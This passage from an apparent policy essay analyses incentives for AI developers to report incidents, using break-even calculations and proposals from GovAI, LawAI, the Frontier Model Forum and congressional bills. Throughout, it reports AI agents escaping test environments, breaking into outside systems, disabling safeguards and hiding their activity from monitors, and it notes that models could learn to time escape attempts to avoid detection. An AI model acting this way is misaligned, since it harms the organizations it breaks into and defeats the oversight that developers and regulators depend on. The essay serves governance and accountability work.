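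Even if reporting removes the whole fine, it is cheaper on average only when the chance of getting caught is above 30/31, or about 97%. Larger fines lower this break-even chance:

| Fine for silence | Total cost if caught | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | $31 million | 97% |
| $3 million (New York's maximum for later violations) | $33 million | 91% |
| $30 million | $60 million | 50% |
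| $300 million (EU maximum for a developer with $10 billion in turnover) | $330 million | 9% |

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to change a developer's decision, but only for incidents that the EU's rules cover. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that the reporting duty has important limitations and that regulators will have to interpret it with its purpose in mind. LawAI gives two examples of the danger of underreporting: an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

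Concealing an incident can also damage trust in a developer more than the incident itself would have. If customers who learned of a cover-up took away another $20 million in business, the break-even chance of discovery under California's fine would fall from 97% to 59%. That loss would have a much bigger effect than the fine, but silence would still be cheaper for a developer that expects to keep its secret.

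The authorities could instead reduce the cost of reporting. Suppose a safe harbor stops plaintiffs from using the developer's report as evidence, cutting the cost of settling from $20 million to $5 million. Reporting would then cost $15 million. With the $1 million fine and no extra loss from a cover-up, the break-even chance would be 15/31, or about 48%. For AI developers, protection in private lawsuits could therefore be worth far more than leniency from a regulator.

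### Who could expose an incident

A developer's chance of getting caught depends heavily on where the agent acted. Another company may notice if the agent enters its systems, but perhaps only a few employees will ever know if the agent disables a safeguard on the developer's own servers.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from developers, independent researchers, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in the mandatory reporting rules.

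Independent researchers can search public websites for traces of agents, as they did with the German wiki. They don't need the developer's permission, so the developer can't control what they publish. But they can't see the developer's private logs, and they may find strange activity without knowing whose agents caused it.

GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. If agents had been required to carry an identifier that a website could record, the wiki's owner could have known whom to contact. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve. Without such rules, a developer could delete its logs before anyone knew to ask for them.

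An evaluator placed inside a company can detect incidents that leave no public trace, but it needs to see the original logs as well as the company's summaries, and to question the engineers. The evaluator may also prompt the company to look harder. Anthropic found its fourth break-in after gathering material for an outside evaluator, METR.

Suppose ten employees know about an internal incident and each has an independent 3% chance of exposing it. The chance of exposure is about 26%. An evaluator with a 50% chance of discovering and disclosing it would raise the total to 63%. Reporting would still not be cheaper in the first calculation, where the break-even chance was 97%, but it would be if the safe harbor had lowered the break-even chance to 48%. In this example, the developer would report only with both the evaluator and the safe harbor, because the 26% chance of exposure without the evaluator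 is also below 48%.

The evaluator has this effect only if the company expects it to disclose problems. An evaluator that needs permission to publish, or fears losing its access, may keep a problem confidential. Company auditors are a cautionary example because they see a great deal but rarely send the SEC a formal report of illegal acts.

A law could give evaluators more independence. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 2026 draft bill that would require developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". These would check whether a developer was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough to deal with catastrophic risks.

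Even a diligent evaluator would depend on automated searches, because people can't read hundreds of millions of records. An agent that hides what it is doing might deceive the evaluator as well as the developer.

### Can developers trust a promise of leniency?

A promise from the Justice Department doesn't bind customers, victims or state regulators, so a developer worried mainly about lawsuits needs protection from a legislature.

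Protection written into a law can also expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for certain monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the act is due to lapse on December 11, 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that losing this protection could change how companies weigh the risks of disclosure.

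The White House has been more generous to companies attacked by AI agents than to the agents' developers. In November its task force urged federal agencies to give companies affected by AI-driven attacks at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" if they voluntarily report cyber incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). In October the task force had warned AI developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported.

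On these terms, Hugging Face could expect leniency for reporting the July break-in, but OpenAI could not. The distinction between them is not entirely clear, because OpenAI's models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, making the company both the source of the attack and one of its victims.

The task force has also discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, but it hasn't adopted any. Broad immunity for developers seems unlikely under this administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). A rule that only kept a report out of court would be a much smaller concession and might be easier to defend.

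### GovAI's plan for near misses

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it. The brief also recommends testing whether leniency would lead to better reports.

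GovAI also proposes piloting safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. A legal duty can force a developer to file a report by the deadline, but it is much harder to force engineers to explain candidly what they think went wrong.

A pilot is a sensible way to start, because nobody knows how much protection developers need. The government could offer protection for one class of incident and compare how quickly and fully developers reported those incidents before and after. With so few leading developers, though, one serious incident could distort the results.

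The Hugging Face case shows why GovAI wants investigations and follow-up as well as reports. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

### Information in return for information

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a different reward: a developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own. Developers would report risks, incidents and near misses, along with their safety measures, to the government, other developers and independent experts. Commercially sensitive details of how they train their models would go only to the government.

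Letting developers see each other's incident reports in exchange for their own could work even when no law has been broken, because the reward is useful information instead of a smaller penalty. If one company reports how an agent escaped from a common type of test environment, its competitors could fix theirs before the same thing happens. But a developer that already knows more than its rivals has less to gain. Another might contribute trivial reports just to receive everyone else's, so somebody would have to judge the quality of the reports.

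Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. In the earlier example, a developer caught hiding an incident would also lose a $50 million deposit, bringing its total cost to $81 million. The break-even chance would fall from 97% to 37% without any change in the fine. But joining would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

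If governments wrote the scheme into law instead, Kolt and colleagues would add a safe harbor from liability "arising from participation". Depending on how lawmakers worded it, the safe harbor might only prevent people from suing a developer over what its report said or using the report against it, or it might also shield the developer from liability for the incident itself.

### Should near misses stay voluntary?

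The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants developers to share most near misses voluntarily. Its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They can use that information only for safety and security.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that developers will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It also warns that a broad reporting duty would produce so many reports that officials might miss the serious ones.

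The volume of reports is a problem. Anthropic's search of its own records flagged millions for closer review. A regulator that asked for a separate report on every suspicious action would learn very little. It could instead ask for monthly totals of blocked attempts, with a full account of any that came close to causing serious harm. GovAI's call for mandatory reports is compatible with this system.

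The Forum also thinks that sharing information shouldn't trigger a duty to report it to the government. Taken too far, this would let a developer tell its competitors about a serious break-in without telling the authorities. It would be better for the duty to depend only on what the agent did, whether or not the developer has shared the information.

The Forum's argument about deadlines is stronger. A developer can usually say within three days that an agent has entered someone else's systems, but it may need weeks to find out why. The law could require a short notice first and an analysis later. A safe harbor could then protect the analysis, which would help other developers most but might also be the most damaging to the developer in court.

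The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for relying on voluntary reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that it has proved insufficient, and calls for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. The Forum credits its information-sharing agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies, but outsiders can't check this because the companies exchange the information privately. Companies can also share information with competitors without telling victims what happened to them.

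### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, it would cover a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It would apply to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, whatever the company's revenue. An agent's escape from a test environment would probably count, although the bill doesn't say so directly.

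The largest developers, perhaps five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have to alert the Commerce Department to certain catastrophic risks within 72 hours, so these companies couldn't rely on keeping such a risk secret.

The bill would let members of the public submit reports, but it doesn't protect whistleblowers. Because it would override state reporting laws, employees in California could lose some of their existing protection with no federal replacement. The bill also gives the department no power to subpoena documents about an incident, so officials would have to rely largely on what the developer chose to tell them.

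Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies that operate AI models to be able to shut them down. Faegre Drinker describes it as a response to hacks by rogue models. The bill could limit the damage from an incident, but it wouldn't give a developer a reason to report one.

### Would a safe harbor hurt victims?

If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company may need the developer's report to prove its case. Keeping that report out of court to encourage developers to be candid could make it harder for the company to recover its losses.

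The safe harbor would do less harm if it protected only the communication, as attorney-client privilege does, and not the underlying facts. Victims could still sue, demand the agent's original logs and question the engineers. The developer would have to preserve those logs and tell victims what had happened to them, since they might not otherwise know they had a claim.

But this compromise makes reporting less attractive. If victims can prove their case from the logs alone, protecting the report might save the developer only $2 million instead of $15 million. In the earlier example, reporting would then cost $28 million and the break-even chance would be 90%. Lawmakers can't give developers strong protection from victims' lawsuits without reducing what victims can recover. For incidents that harm outsiders, larger fines for silence are a fairer way to encourage reporting.

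### Would developers stop looking?

A developer that has to report every incident it finds may run fewer tests or avoid searching old records. This is the problem Arlen described, in which companies prefer not to look for their own wrongdoing, and heavier fines for failing to report could make it worse.

One response is to exempt behavior that a test was designed to provoke, as California does for deception, but only while the agent stays inside the test environment. The exemption should end once the agent affects a real organization. Otherwise, a developer could excuse break-ins like the one at Hugging Face by pointing out that they began in a test.

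The law could also require a minimum amount of testing and monitoring, with outside verifiers to check it, so that a developer couldn't avoid its reporting duty by choosing not to look for problems. But good testing may be harder to define than good bookkeeping, because models change quickly and researchers keep finding new ways for them to fail.

AI developers could also reduce the number of reports they make in a way that a company with a bribery problem can't. When monitors detect a model's escape attempts, the developer might train the model to stop making them. This could make the model safer, or it could teach the model to attempt escapes only when they are hard to detect. Reports would fall in either case, so a regulator should not treat a low count as proof of safety or reward developers for it.

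### Publicity and the power to choose

Disclosure can be good publicity. A report about an agent that got around its safeguards makes the model look powerful and the developer look honest. A company could publish several harmless incidents and keep quiet about an embarrassing one. It could do this without lying, because it usually decides whether an event was "significant" or whether a risk had "materially" increased.

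More specific triggers would leave less room for this. A rule could require a report whenever an agent used credentials it wasn't given, entered an outside organization's systems or disabled monitoring. Some of these events would be trivial, but outsiders could judge that for themselves. Developers should help write the rules they must follow, since they know how their systems work, but they shouldn't have the final say.

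Credit should also depend on whether the company's report includes the evidence, when employees first knew, what failed and what the company changed. An independent reviewer should check the fix before the regulator closes the case, a step that the aviation regulator skipped at Southwest Airlines.

### Matching the rule to the event

A single safe harbor for every AI incident would be too generous in some cases and too weak in others. The rules could instead depend on who was affected and whether anyone at the company did something wrong:

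| Event | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| A safeguard blocks an agent in time | Confidential reports, mostly as totals; no penalty for the event |
| An agent breaks limits inside the company | Mandatory confidential report; safe harbor for the analysis |
| An agent affects outsiders | Prompt notice to victims and the government; large fine for silence; victims can still sue |
| Employees order, knowingly allow or conceal a crime | Criminal law and the CEP |

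Near misses are the best candidates for aviation-style reporting. They have no victims, so forgiving them deprives nobody of a legal claim, and a confidential report does the developer little harm. Wei and Heim discuss how reporting systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. An agency without enforcement powers could collect near-miss reports from AI developers, as NASA does from pilots.

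Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation, though. Thousands of pilots could have written a report that has no name on it, but an unnamed report about a leading AI model might have come from only five or six companies, and the technical details could identify which one. The agency may have to publish patterns across many reports instead of individual cases.

Incidents inside the company need a stricter rule because an agent that defeats its safeguards once may do so again somewhere more dangerous. Few outsiders could discover such an incident, so a reporting duty would also need evaluators inside the company or protected whistleblowers.

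When an AI agent harms outsiders, reporting quickly matters more than explaining the incident fully, because victims can't change their passwords or shut down a compromised server until they know about the break-in. A regulator could reduce the fine for a developer that missed the reporting deadline but reported the incident before anyone else exposed it. That would give the developer a reason to report late rather than never, though the discount should shrink with each day of delay. Even a developer seeking leniency should have to stop the agents immediately.
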